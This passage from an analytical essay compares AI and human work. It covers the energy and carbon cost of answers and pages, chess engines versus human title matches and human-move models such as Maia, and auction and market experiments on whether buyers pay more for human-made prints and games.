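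For longer jobs, the comparison also depends on which human energy we count. *TokWatt* puts one task for an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, at 150 Wh, though this rests on a single estimate. A person uses that much in 24 minutes if we count the energy for her body and upbringing, in about an hour and a quarter if we count only her body, and in seven and a half hours if we count only her brain. If we count only the 1 extra watt she uses to think, she could think for 150 hours.

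These comparisons also assume that both answers are right. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) divides the energy a model uses by the number of questions it gets right. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, each correct answer took between 0.54 and 815 Wh, depending on the model, its settings and the hardware. Among configurations that got at least 80 per cent of the questions right, the range was still 1.5 to 50 Wh. Choosing the right model may therefore save as much energy as choosing between a model and a person.

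### Charging a writer's life to a page

Before Altman spoke, researchers had already counted much more than food when estimating the emissions from human work. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues compared the greenhouse gases from human and AI work in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024). They knew of no earlier study that had done so. Their calculation for a human writer has three steps.

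1. An average resident of the United States causes about 15 tonnes of emissions a year, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Spread over every hour of the year, that is 1.7 kg an hour.
2. A typical author writes 300 words an hour, a rate they took from a magazine article about Mark Twain. A 250-word page therefore takes about 0.8 hours.
3. The page costs about 1,400 grams. For a resident of India, whose yearly emissions are 1.9 tonnes, it costs about 180 grams.

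The 1,400 grams include a share of the writer's driving, heating and shopping, most of which has nothing to do with the page.

For ChatGPT they took an informal online estimate of 0.38 grams per query and added 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that it answered 10 million queries a day. That makes 2.2 grams. They concluded that AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less per page than a person. (Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640. Their ratio of 1,100 for ChatGPT and an American presumably assumes that one query yields more than a page.)

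These figures are out of date, since they describe a ChatGPT built on GPT-3, but the treatment of training is still instructive. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, as much energy as the food for about 63 childhoods of 20 years. Spread over a month's 300 million queries, that is 4.3 Wh each, a tenth of the 42 Wh of childhood energy attributed to a ten-minute human answer. A model can spread its training over far more answers than one person could give in a lifetime. Tomlinson and colleagues counted the model's training but not the writer's childhood, which is the reverse of the bias that TweakTown saw in Altman's remark.

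The paper became controversial when Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted a chart from it. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans* quotes his claim that AI emits 3 to 4 orders of magnitude less carbon dioxide than doing the work "manually or with the help of a computer". This overstates the results, because 3 to 4 orders of magnitude means 1,000 to 10,000 times, and the largest ratio in the paper, for pictures, was 2,900. If only the computer is counted, the gap is much smaller, since running a laptop for 0.8 hours causes 27 grams of emissions, about 12 times ChatGPT's 2.2 grams.

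The laptop figure is nevertheless the study's best evidence for AI, because it leaves out the emissions from people's everyday lives. It still needs an adjustment, since people who use ChatGPT also have a computer switched on, if only for a minute or so. Including everyday emissions would also add more for the user than for the model. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute typing a query and four seconds waiting causes 30 grams of emissions, about 15 times as much as the AI.

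Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that one can't attribute a person's total carbon footprint to their profession. She also said that nobody outside OpenAI knew how large its model was, where it ran or how much energy it used. Companies have since disclosed a little more. *Gemini's Environmental Impact Measured* reports that Google measured its Gemini models for a year and found a smaller footprint than it had expected from earlier estimates.

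Bill Tomlinson answered critics by comparing AI with what people would otherwise use. In an interview with UC Irvine (2023), his university, he said that AI is "a train wreck" compared with a word processor, but that it does the work of a human collaborator. His point is fair for some uses, though a student who asks a chatbot to fix her commas may be replacing a spell checker.

He and two of his co-authors later made a new estimate with one of AI's environmental critics. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) left out training for both the person and the model, and counted only a share of home electricity for an American writer. By this count, a 500-word page took the person 0.85 kWh and Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized model from Meta, 0.020 kWh. Across energy, carbon, water and money, the figures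 for the human page were 40 to 150 times the model's in the United States, but only 3.4 to 16 times in India. They warned that larger models might use more energy than human workers, especially in India.

They also calculated the energy ratio using all the primary energy an average American uses, including fuel for transport and industry, which raises it from 44 to about 860. At that rate, ten minutes of a person's time would use about 1,700 Wh, which is 10,000 times the 0.17 Wh of extra energy for thinking, even though the person and her answer are the same in both cases.

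Studies of other tasks don't all favour AI. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its author's earlier finding that language models probably emit about ten times as much carbon as manual software development on comparable tasks.

### When a person's upkeep is a production cost

Ren and colleagues argue that environmental accounts of human work should include the worker's life outside work. They say an employer rents part of a person's life and pays a wage that supports all of it, so the accounts should cover all of it too. They want to stop companies from ignoring burdens that fall on others.

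Counting a writer's upkeep makes sense for a firm that is choosing equipment. The firm avoids the energy needed to run and cool a server if it doesn't buy one, just as it avoids a writer's wage, which pays for her food and heating, if it doesn't hire her. Since the firm has no further interest in how she lives, it treats her upkeep as part of the price of a page.

A worker still has to eat after a firm stops paying her. In a hypothetical village, 100 people eat 280 kWh of food a day between them. Their bookkeeper answers 40 questions a day, at ten minutes each, until the village gives the job to a chatbot. Counting all the energy her body uses while she works, the energy per answer falls from 19 Wh to 0.34 Wh, an apparent saving of about 750 Wh a day. But the bookkeeper still eats, so the village's food use stays at 280 kWh a day, and it now uses 14 Wh of electricity as well.

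The village has gained almost seven hours of her time, which may be worth a great deal, but it hasn't saved her food. The villagers never counted her food as an input to bookkeeping, because they grow food so that they and their neighbours can eat. Counting her life as an input to production assumes that she exists to produce answers. A society whose aims include the lives of its members should count her meals among the useful results when it works out its efficiency.

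Some upkeep counts toward production even for such a society. If a country sends a technician to Antarctica to read instruments, it has to ship in her food and fuel, which an automatic station would save. Jobs within the country can also cause emissions that would not otherwise occur. *MADP* (2026), a study of invoice processing, attributes 3.5 kg of emissions a day to an office worker's commuting, heating, air conditioning and equipment. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 365 grams for one of Tomlinson's pages, roughly a quarter of the original figure. How much of this would be saved by replacing the worker depends on what happens to the office, because an office with one empty desk needs almost as much heating as before.

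The number of questions can change too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that lower resource use per task doesn't guarantee lower total use. A person who takes ten minutes to answer a question uses about as much energy as 57 short chatbot answers, if we count the energy used by the whole body. Even by this measure, which favors the chatbot, someone who used to ask a colleague one question a day and now asks a chatbot 100 uses more energy. Altman accepts that total consumption is a fair concern.

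The comparison is informative when any correct answer will do, as when a shopkeeper needs the rate of sales tax on a bag of flour. Getting one more answer from a chatbot uses about a third of a watt-hour, which a 75-watt laptop uses in 16 seconds. If a person would have to keep a laptop running for ten minutes to find the rate, the chatbot very probably saves energy, and we can conclude this without assigning a value to a human life.

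However, firms will rarely choose between a person and a model based on energy use. At an assumed 15 cents per kWh, the electricity for a 500-word page from Llama-3-70B costs 0.3 cents. Ren and colleagues estimate that a person earning the US federal minimum wage would be paid $12.08 for the same page. A firm whose customers are equally happy with either page would choose the model to save on wages, even if the model used ten times as much electricity.

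## Chess: the best move, a human contest and a model of human play

Machines have played chess better than people for decades, yet people still play it and pay to watch others play. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. Anyone can now download a much stronger chess program, or engine, for free. If better and cheaper producers always replaced the others, professional human chess should have ended by now.

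Suppose the best move in a position is a quiet rook retreat, but most club players would take a pawn instead. Someone who wants the strongest move should use an engine, which will find the retreat. Someone watching a championship wants to see what the player at the board finds. A coach who wants to know where her pupil will go wrong needs a program that predicts the pawn capture, so the strongest engine is a poor choice for her.

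### The strongest move

Chess players and engines both have Elo ratings, which turn past results into a forecast. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, the weaker side's forecast is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400)).

Magnus Carlsen led the International Chess Federation (FIDE) list for December 2026 with a rating of 2804 (Sportal.bg, *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, 2026, in Bulgarian), and was the only player above 2800. In May, CCRL (2026), a volunteer project that tests engines against each other, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 for fast games. If the two ratings were comparable, the gap of 988 points would mean that Carlsen would be expected to score 0.0034 points a game against Stockfish, or one draw in about 150 games.

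The two ratings come from separate pools of players, however, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, even though both lists are for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. But the conclusion holds even if the error is large. If the true gap were only 750 points, the human could expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^1.875), or about 0.013 points a game, which is equivalent to one draw in 38 games.

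When the goal is to find the best move, the engine comes close to dominating the human, since it finds better moves in less time and at almost no cost. It doesn't need human examples either, as DeepMind showed with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaZero's method, which the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero copies.

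1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the result.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it uses the network to search through many possible continuations, and this search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

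At the start the program's moves are close to random, but some games still end in checkmate, and the rules determine who won. The program can learn from these results without anyone showing it a good move.

### Whether a person still helps the engine

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a human paired with an AI plays worse chess than the AI alone, but they cite no match or study.

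The claim was apparently false in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won. Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue had beaten, later wrote that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers.

Engines have become far stronger since then. A person who accepted every suggestion would do as well as the engine, so the team can do worse only if the person overrules the engine or wastes time on the clock. Even a very good partner could easily do harm, because so few mistakes are left to correct. Suppose an engine makes a serious mistake in 10 positions out of 10,000, and its partner catches half of these but also replaces one good move in 1,000 with a bad one. The partner removes 5 mistakes and adds about 10, so the team makes about 15 mistakes, compared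 with 10 for the engine alone.

The nearest thing to current evidence is correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and have days to think about a move. Most top-level games are drawn, though players with engines still sometimes make mistakes and lose. These results can't show whether a person still improves an engine's play, because both sides have engines and nobody can tell how much of a player's success comes from judgement and how much from extra computing time. A proper test would match an engine against the same engine assisted by a grandmaster, over several hundred games on equal hardware. Nobody seems to have published such a test with a current engine. Given the rating gap, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that the person no longer helps, but the team might play as well as the engine alone rather than worse.

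### A contest between two people

In November 2026 the world champion, Gukesh D of India, began a 14-game title match in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. A free chess program would beat Gukesh almost every time, but FIDE (2026) estimated the event's total budget at $8.5 million in its call for bids. The match regulations (FIDE, 2026) set the prize fund at $2.5 million, with $200,000 for each game won and, in most cases, an equal split of the rest. Sindarov led by two wins to none after seven games, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026), so he had already earned $400,000.

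Engines have championships too. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela won an online cup with 32 entrants and two other events with around 40 each. CCRL has tested 2,782 programs, while chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players* (2026) counted 297,286 active human players in June. This comparison is crude, because a single engine can serve millions of people who would never enter it in a tournament.

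The New Indian Express' *The rise of chess watchalongs in India* describes more than 100 fans in Mumbai watching the title match together while grandmasters explained the moves. Fans pay about 500 rupees for events like this, although FIDE streams the match free on YouTube. Some of that money is for the company and the commentary, but the fans also chose to watch a human match when they could have watched two engines play better chess at home.

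Commentators on the contest still use engines to tell the audience who is winning, and ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) lists AI-powered estimates of each player's chances among the features of the official broadcast. Engines also show how precisely people play. The New Indian Express' *World Championship*, a report on the first game, gives Gukesh an accuracy of 98.6 per cent and Sindarov 98.5. Gukesh had used more than 90 of the 120 minutes he had for the first 40 moves, and part of the appeal was watching him get through the rest without a mistake. An engine that played the same moves in a second would have given the audience much less to watch.

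The philosopher Bernard Suits explained in *The Grasshopper* (1978) why a better way of getting a result can spoil the activity. In his account, the players of a game pursue a result that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball lying in a hole. They may use only permitted means, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole by hand. The players accept these rules because they make the game possible. Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

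So the restriction on means is part of the goal. A golfer who carries the ball to the hole has stopped playing golf, and therefore hasn't found a more efficient way to play it. But Suits's definition doesn't require players to be human. Two engines can follow the laws of chess, though it is doubtful that they accept the rules for the sake of playing. A further restriction on who may take part excludes engines from the title match.

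To enforce that restriction, FIDE requires players to arrive ten minutes early for a security check and bans them from bringing phones into the playing area. They can leave the venue during a game only with the chief arbiter's permission and an arbiter beside them. Breaking these rules can cost a player up to $10,000. If the organisers were selling strong moves, it would be much cheaper to put a laptop on each side of the board. A player who secretly used one would make better moves but ruin the match as a contest between humans.

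This is good evidence that strong moves are not the product, but weaker evidence that people want to see humans. A ban on secret help would make sense even if spectators cared only about a fair contest, and FIDE would also punish a player for taking advice from another grandmaster. Giving both players an engine, as correspondence chess does, would also make the contest fair. But the title match still bans engines, which suggests that spectators and sponsors want more than fairness.

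The rules also allow players to use ideas that came from engines. Players spend months before a match preparing openings with engines, and Defector describes them trying to understand why the moves in their files are supposed to be good. During the game, they have to remember those moves, or manage without them once the opponent does something unexpected. The rules forbid engine help only after the game starts, and setting that limit elsewhere would have produced a different contest.

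### Predicting what a person would play

The coach with the pawn-grabbing pupil needs a model of human play rather than the strongest engine or a contest, because the right answer to her question is whatever people of a certain strength actually do. Engines have a similar weakness as practice partners. An engine that occasionally plays random moves will lose to a beginner, but not in the way another beginner would.

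Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built a program called Maia for this purpose and presented it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Its network resembles AlphaZero's, but it learned from games between people instead of games against itself. Training rewarded the network for predicting the move the person had made in each position, even when that move was a blunder. The team made nine versions for players of different strengths, from Maia-1100 to Maia-1900.

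The usual test is move-matching accuracy, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines as the fraction of positions in which a system correctly predicts the human's move. Each version of Maia scored above 50 per cent at its best. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared Maia with several versions of Leela and sorted the moves by quality, from the best moves to blunders. At almost every level of quality, every version of Maia predicted human moves better than every version of Leela. Maia's lead was about as large for less obvious moves as for obvious ones.

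Later models have gained a few percentage points. Monroe and colleagues compared them on 884,049 positions from fast games on the website Lichess, leaving out the first ten moves and all moves played after a player ran short of time.

| Model | Uses earlier moves in the game | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
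| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Yes | 57.1% |

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model for all skill levels. Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, also imitates when people stop to think and when they resign. Maia-3 is Monroe and colleagues' own model. GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, did better than Maia-2 even though it wasn't designed for chess, perhaps because its training data included many human games.

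Earlier moves help predict a person's next move because people make plans and stick to them. A perfect chess player could ignore how the position arose, apart from a few technicalities such as the right to castle, but someone who has spent five moves preparing an attack will probably attack. *Otter* (2026) introduces a still newer model that also takes the clock into account, and claims the best accuracy so far.

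No model could predict human moves with 100 per cent accuracy, so 57 per cent may be better than it sounds. If 60 per cent of players at some level would take the pawn and 40 per cent would retreat the rook, the best possible guess is right 60 per cent of the time. It is unclear how far above 57 per cent a model could get.

Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3 and Leela, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the goal unusually well. Trained on human games, the design gave the best predictions of human moves in their comparison. Trained on games Leela had played against itself, it made the full engine more than 100 Elo points stronger. Their conclusion that strength and compatibility with humans need not be opposing goals holds for the design, but one set of answers can't serve both goals in every position. If most people would take a pawn when retreating is best,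 the move that correctly predicts human play is not the best move.

Unlike AlphaZero, Maia could not have learned its task from the rules alone, just as a language model could not learn English without text that people wrote. Maia's need for human games has given little protection to the people who supplied them. They played for fun on a free website, and researchers can keep training new models on the recorded games until human habits change. Maia can even replace people as opponents. A beginner who wants an evenly matched game can play a model of someone at her level at any hour, and she may not miss having a human opponent.

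### How far chess resembles other work

A fair objection is that chess is a pastime. Nobody needs a chess move for anything outside the game, whereas most production supplies things that people would want however they were produced. A patient with a broken wrist has no reason to admire a doctor who forgoes an X-ray to make the diagnosis harder. Suits's account applies to activities that people take up partly for their obstacles, and it gives no reason to keep obstacles in accountancy or plumbing.

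Some serious activities also restrict the means allowed, though. A driving test would be worthless if the examiner drove the route instead of the candidate, even if the examiner drove it better. An essay assignment is likewise worthless if the pupil hands in a chatbot's essay. Besides the performance itself, these activities produce a more capable person or information about how capable the person is, and a better performance by somebody else provides neither.

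Maia's task has counterparts outside games. A stadium manager planning for a fire needs to know where frightened people will run. A program that finds the quickest way out doesn't predict this, and people could be killed if the manager mistook its route for a forecast.

AlphaZero's success is harder to repeat in tasks that lack exact rules and a clear result. Chess has both, so a program can play millions of games against itself and score each one. Self-play can't test whether a condolence letter would comfort a widow. Where such a check is missing, machines may need human examples or human judges for longer than they did in chess.

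A preference for humans is also unusually easy to enforce in chess. FIDE can search two players and watch them for five hours, but a reader who wants a novel by a human has no similar way to check that a human wrote it.

Even with that protection, the preference supports few people. Two players out of nearly 300,000 share the title match's $2.5 million. Alireza Firouzja won $80,000 that autumn at the pilot of a new tour for 24 players, according to Sportal.bg. Most other players would have to pay an entry fee to compete. If accountants survived only in the way chess players have, a few would be famous and the rest would do accounting as a hobby.

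## Art prints and computer games: do buyers pay for human authorship?

Chess spectators know they are paying to watch people, and organisers can search the players for phones. Someone who buys a picture or a computer game gets an object or a file, and may like one made by a machine just as much. Economists have begun to test with real money whether buyers pay extra for human work, and their results seem to conflict. In auctions of art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made work much more than that of AI-generated work. In a market for computer games, buyers offered more for games designed by an AI alone, even when they knew who had designed them.

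### What being the only copy adds to a print

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes auctions he ran with Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical prints that were described as having different amounts of AI involvement. Human-made work was valued 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, compared with 21 per cent more for AI-generated work. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work feel reproducible, however many copies the seller says there are.

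These percentages measure what uniqueness adds to a print's value, not what human authorship adds. If bidders would pay $10 for a human-made print that exists in many copies, they would pay $14.40 for the only copy. They might like an AI image better and pay $13 for one of many copies and $15.73 for the only one. The AI print would then sell for more in both cases, even though uniqueness added more to the price of the human-made print. Imas's essay gives the percentages without the prices, so readers can't tell which kind of print people valued more. They can calculate that uniqueness raised the value of human prints relative to AI prints by about 19 per cent (1.44 ÷ 1.21).

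Imas and Madarasz (2021) argue that an object becomes more valuable to its owner when other people want it and can't have it, which could explain why people care about being the only owner. In their experiments, willingness to pay roughly doubled when buyers learned that a random group of people would have no chance to get the product. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and because the exclusion was random, they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from it.

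If this motive explains the auctions, the human artist may be replaceable. A bidder who wants to own something nobody else can have has a goal that concerns other people, but not the artist. Human authorship helps only because she trusts a painter not to make a thousand more. A seller who proved that he had deleted an AI image and everything needed to recreate it might reassure her just as well. Alternatively, bidders may want a connection with the artist and feel it more strongly when they own the only print. An auction of AI prints sold with such proof could help decide between these explanations. If uniqueness then added 44 per cent, the artist's main role would have been to guarantee rarity.

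### Whether richer people buy more human work

Imas uses the auctions to support a forecast about jobs, which has four steps.

1. AI makes ordinary goods cheap, so people's incomes buy more.
2. People who get richer don't buy proportionally more of everything. They shift towards goods with a high income elasticity, meaning that demand for them grows faster than income.
3. Goods that people value for the human behind them have a high income elasticity, because wanting what others lack is a desire that people never satisfy for long.
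4. Spending and employment therefore move into what Imas calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of the value of the product. He includes teaching, nursing and hospitality as well as art.

Imas's main precedent is the history of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because food became cheap and people spent their extra income on other things. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors. He also points out that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and much more than that multiple on eating out, entertainment and education.

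This evidence supports step 2 better than step 3. Rich families eat out more, but few restaurants sell the same meal for less without a waiter, so their spending can't show whether they would keep the waiter if they had that choice. Imas's Starbucks example comes closer to showing this, since the company tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes on the cups, and better seats don't require extra staff.

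Imas claims only that the share of national income paid to workers won't shrink to nothing, and allows that it may fall. He thinks the argument works best for rich countries and worries more about poorer ones that live by producing commodities for them. He also told Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune profile *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, that the transition might go too fast for workers to adapt. In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, introduced him as a professor at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. Imas therefore works for a company that sells the technology whose effects he forecasts. He acknowledged in the interview that economists have no data on how demand would respond.

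Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, made the most serious objection in a comment on Imas's essay. At any given time since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers and the like. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of their spending that goes to human performers is roughly zero. Trammell's explanation is that inventors kept supplying new things to buy, and he expects AI to speed this up. Imas answers a similar point in the essay by noting that education, care, hospitality and other local services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of these people do work for which there is no machine alternative yet, so the figure doesn't show how many of them customers would keep by choice.

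Patel raised a different problem. Only humans prefer human baristas, so when people spend part of their income on machine-made goods, that money goes to a part of the economy where nobody has that preference. The human part could shrink as a share of the total even if everyone preferred human baristas. The forecast also assumes that people still direct production and have money to spend.

### Games designed by people and by an AI

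In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a market in which human designers competed with an AI. Their three preregistered studies involved 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 computer games.

In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games. They started from plain black-and-white games, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the program each time. Between rounds, they tried out the latest version. For the AI-designed games, a language model was asked to make the same basic games more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one message per game to the same coding agent and could not test the result or ask for changes. An AI therefore wrote the code for every game in the experiment, and the "human" games were those whose ideas came from people.

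Each participant then stated the most she would pay to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A computer drew a random price between $0 and $1, and she paid that price if it was below her maximum. Her best choice was to state her true maximum, because her answer decided whether she bought but not what she paid. Someone who values a game at 40 cents but states 60 may pay 50. If she states 20, she may miss the chance to buy it for 30.

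Buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for other participants' games. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and had 549 new buyers judge their work. Buyers also offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the offers varied). They rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. One reason may be that writing down ideas takes people effort. Amateurs sent the coding agent 60 words per game and professionals sent 89, while the AI sent 235.

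To find out whether buyers cared who had designed a game, the experiment labelled the games for some of them and not for others. Without labels, the AI's lead reflects only how good the games are. With labels, it reflects quality minus whatever extra the buyer will pay for a human designer, so

premium for a human designer = AI's lead without labels − AI's lead with labels.

| Buyers | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with labels | Implied premium for a human designer |
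|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 only | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Studies 1 and 3 together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents |

Neither premium differs significantly from zero. Buyers in Study 3 had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled who had designed 92.8 per cent of the games. Buyers who saw no labels could hardly tell who had designed a game, putting the chance that it was a human at 59.3 per cent for the AI's games and 58.2 per cent for the human ones.

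However, the experiment can't rule out a modest preference for humans. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the premium of roughly −4 to 13 cents in Study 1 and −5 to 7 cents for both studies together. Seven cents would be almost a fifth of the average price of a human game, but it would barely offset the AI's lead of 6.8 cents and leave almost nothing for a human designer's wages.

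Conlon and Schwardmann list other reasons for caution. Buyers played for about a minute and paid in cents, and the designers worked for minutes rather than weeks. They expect their results to apply to the creative work in many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music or books. Their experiment also did not test designers who ask an AI for ten ideas and pick the best, which may be closer to how professionals now work.

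The designers had a goal of their own, which the buyers' prices didn't measure. More than 80 per cent were at least moderately proud of their game, and a similar share would pay to have it on a public website. An AI couldn't give them that pride by making a better game. But their pride didn't make buyers value their games more, and it fell slightly after they watched the AI design one. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that buyers would value its game at 9 cents less than theirs, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less.

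### What people say and what they pay

The missing premium in the games market is surprising, because many studies have found that people think less of creative work when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews this research, citing experiments in which an AI label lowered people's ratings of the same paintings for beauty, profundity and worth, and similar results for music and for the credibility of news headlines. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) finds the effect in creative writing too and reports that several attempts to reduce it failed.

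People don't have to spend money to give a rating, however. In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but none had to. Abel and Johnson explain in Stuff (2025) that they had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and showed it to more than 650 people, only some of whom knew that AI had written it. People said they preferred stories by humans, yet most put as much time and money into reading the story when it carried an AI label as when it didn't.

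An earlier finding suggests that a human label adds value through comparison with AI. In experiments published in 2023, Horton, White and Iyengar showed people art with various labels. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made work more when they saw it beside AI-made work, but valued the same piece no more highly when nobody mentioned AI. The finding may now be mainly of historical interest, since many people who look at a picture today will wonder about AI without a reminder. It also can't explain the result for games. A quarter of the games in Study 3 were made by the AI and labelled that way, so about two thirds of buyers would have seen at least one among their four.

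There is still little evidence from purchases, and not all of it favours humans. For *The Creativity of AI*, researchers commissioned drawings and paintings from artists, made versions of them with an image generator, and auctioned both. The AI's landscapes drew higher bids. Goldberg and Lam studied a real online market for images and, according to Stanford GSB, concluded that AI-generated images act as substitutes for human-made ones.

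### Why prints and games might differ

The two experiments measured different things, which explains part of the conflict between them. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how much more people pay for a human designer, and found almost no difference. Imas and Mandel measured how much more people pay for the only copy, and found that this depends on the maker. Both findings could be right even if buyers of ordinary prints don't care who made them.

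Uniqueness may well matter, since buyers who paid for a minute with a game owned nothing afterwards. Nearly every game in Study 1 had only one buyer, but the experiment didn't sell the games as exclusive, so buyers who enjoy having what others lack had little reason to see them that way. If uniqueness explains the difference, human authorship is worth most for originals and small editions, and least for the films, games and stock images that sell in millions of identical copies.

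A simple division between physical and digital goods doesn't fit as well, since a song is as easy to copy as a game. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI-generated songs, but that their preferences shifted when they learned where the songs came from. People may hear a song as a message from its writer, but not think of a game about stacking falling blocks that way.

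The extent of the human's contribution may matter more. A game labelled as human came from "another participant who worked with an AI", and that participant wrote only a few dozen words of instructions. A buyer who admires skill or effort would find little of either to pay for. If that is the reason, the experiment shows only that buyers pay no premium for a person directing a machine. It doesn't show what they would pay for a game that somebody had spent a year programming by hand.

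This explanation would be bad news for most creative workers if they come to work mainly by directing AI. But there is some evidence that people can value direction. Participants in the 2023 experiments valued art labelled as a collaboration between a human and an AI less than human art but more than art by AI alone. MIT Sloan describes a study in which people thought better of content once they learned that humans had been involved, while their opinion of purely AI-generated content stayed the same. At the top of the market, collectors pay a great deal for direction. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) lists the prices from *Augmented Intelligence*, a Christie's sale of AI art that took $728,784, including $277,200 for one AI-driven work by the artist Refik Anadol.

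Unlike Anadol, who is famous, the game designers were anonymous strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann mention that knowing the designer might lead a buyer to prefer human work when a label doesn't. A father would presumably pay more than 37 cents to play a game his daughter had designed, even if an AI had written all the code.

An experiment would have to vary these differences separately to show which of them matters. It could sell works made by a person alone, a person directing an AI, and an AI alone in the same market, offering each kind as single copies and mass editions, on paper and on a screen. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes planned auctions of art prints and mugs with haiku on them, which would cover part of this. Each bidder would see either only human-made or only AI-made items, after a first step that screens out pictures and poems whose origin people can guess.

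### Would a perfect copy do?

Even if buyers paid a large premium for human-made goods, it would be unclear what they wanted. Some want a nice picture and use the artist as a sign of quality. Others want to feel that they own a human's work. Still others want a human to have made the work, whether or not they ever find out. Two questions help distinguish these goals.

- Would a perfect copy do, if the buyer knew it was a copy?
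- Would a perfect copy do, if she falsely believed it was genuine?

Suppose a jeweller offers a widow $500 to exchange her wedding ring for one that matches it down to the last scratch. If she accepts, her goal is output-only, meaning that any ring with the right properties meets it. If she refuses, he offers to swap the rings, pay her the $500 and give her a pill that makes her forget the conversation. A woman who wanted only the feeling of wearing her husband's ring would accept, since she would have the same feeling and more money. If she still refuses, she wants that particular ring, and falsely believing she has it would not give her what she wants.

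She has to answer before the swap. Once deceived, she would be satisfied either way, so her answer wouldn't show whether she wanted the thing itself or only the feeling of having it. The example also leaves out resale, which matters for art. In *Artificial Authenticity*, Adler (2023) asks why people pay vast sums for originals when anyone can download or 3D-print identical copies. Some collectors may love the original, but others may buy it only because they expect the next buyer to pay for it.

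The same questions apply to human authorship if one replaces the copy with an equally good work by a machine.

| What the buyer wants | An equally good AI print, honestly labelled | An AI print she falsely believes a human made | Can AI replace the artist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attractive picture | Will do | Will do | Yes |
| The feeling of owning a human's work | Won't do | Will do | Only by deceiving her |
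| A picture a human made | Won't do | Won't do, though she may never know | No |

People's intuitions about copies depend on the kind of object. Yale Daily News describes research led by the psychologist George Newman on whether a replica of a destroyed artwork keeps the original's value. Participants regarded a copy of a tool as equivalent to the original, whoever made it. They regarded a replica of an artwork much like the original if the original artist had made it, but not if another artist had. So they cared more about a link with the artist than about the particular canvas. Their answers fit the bottom two rows of the table equally well, because they knew each object's history.

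### What a false label can supply

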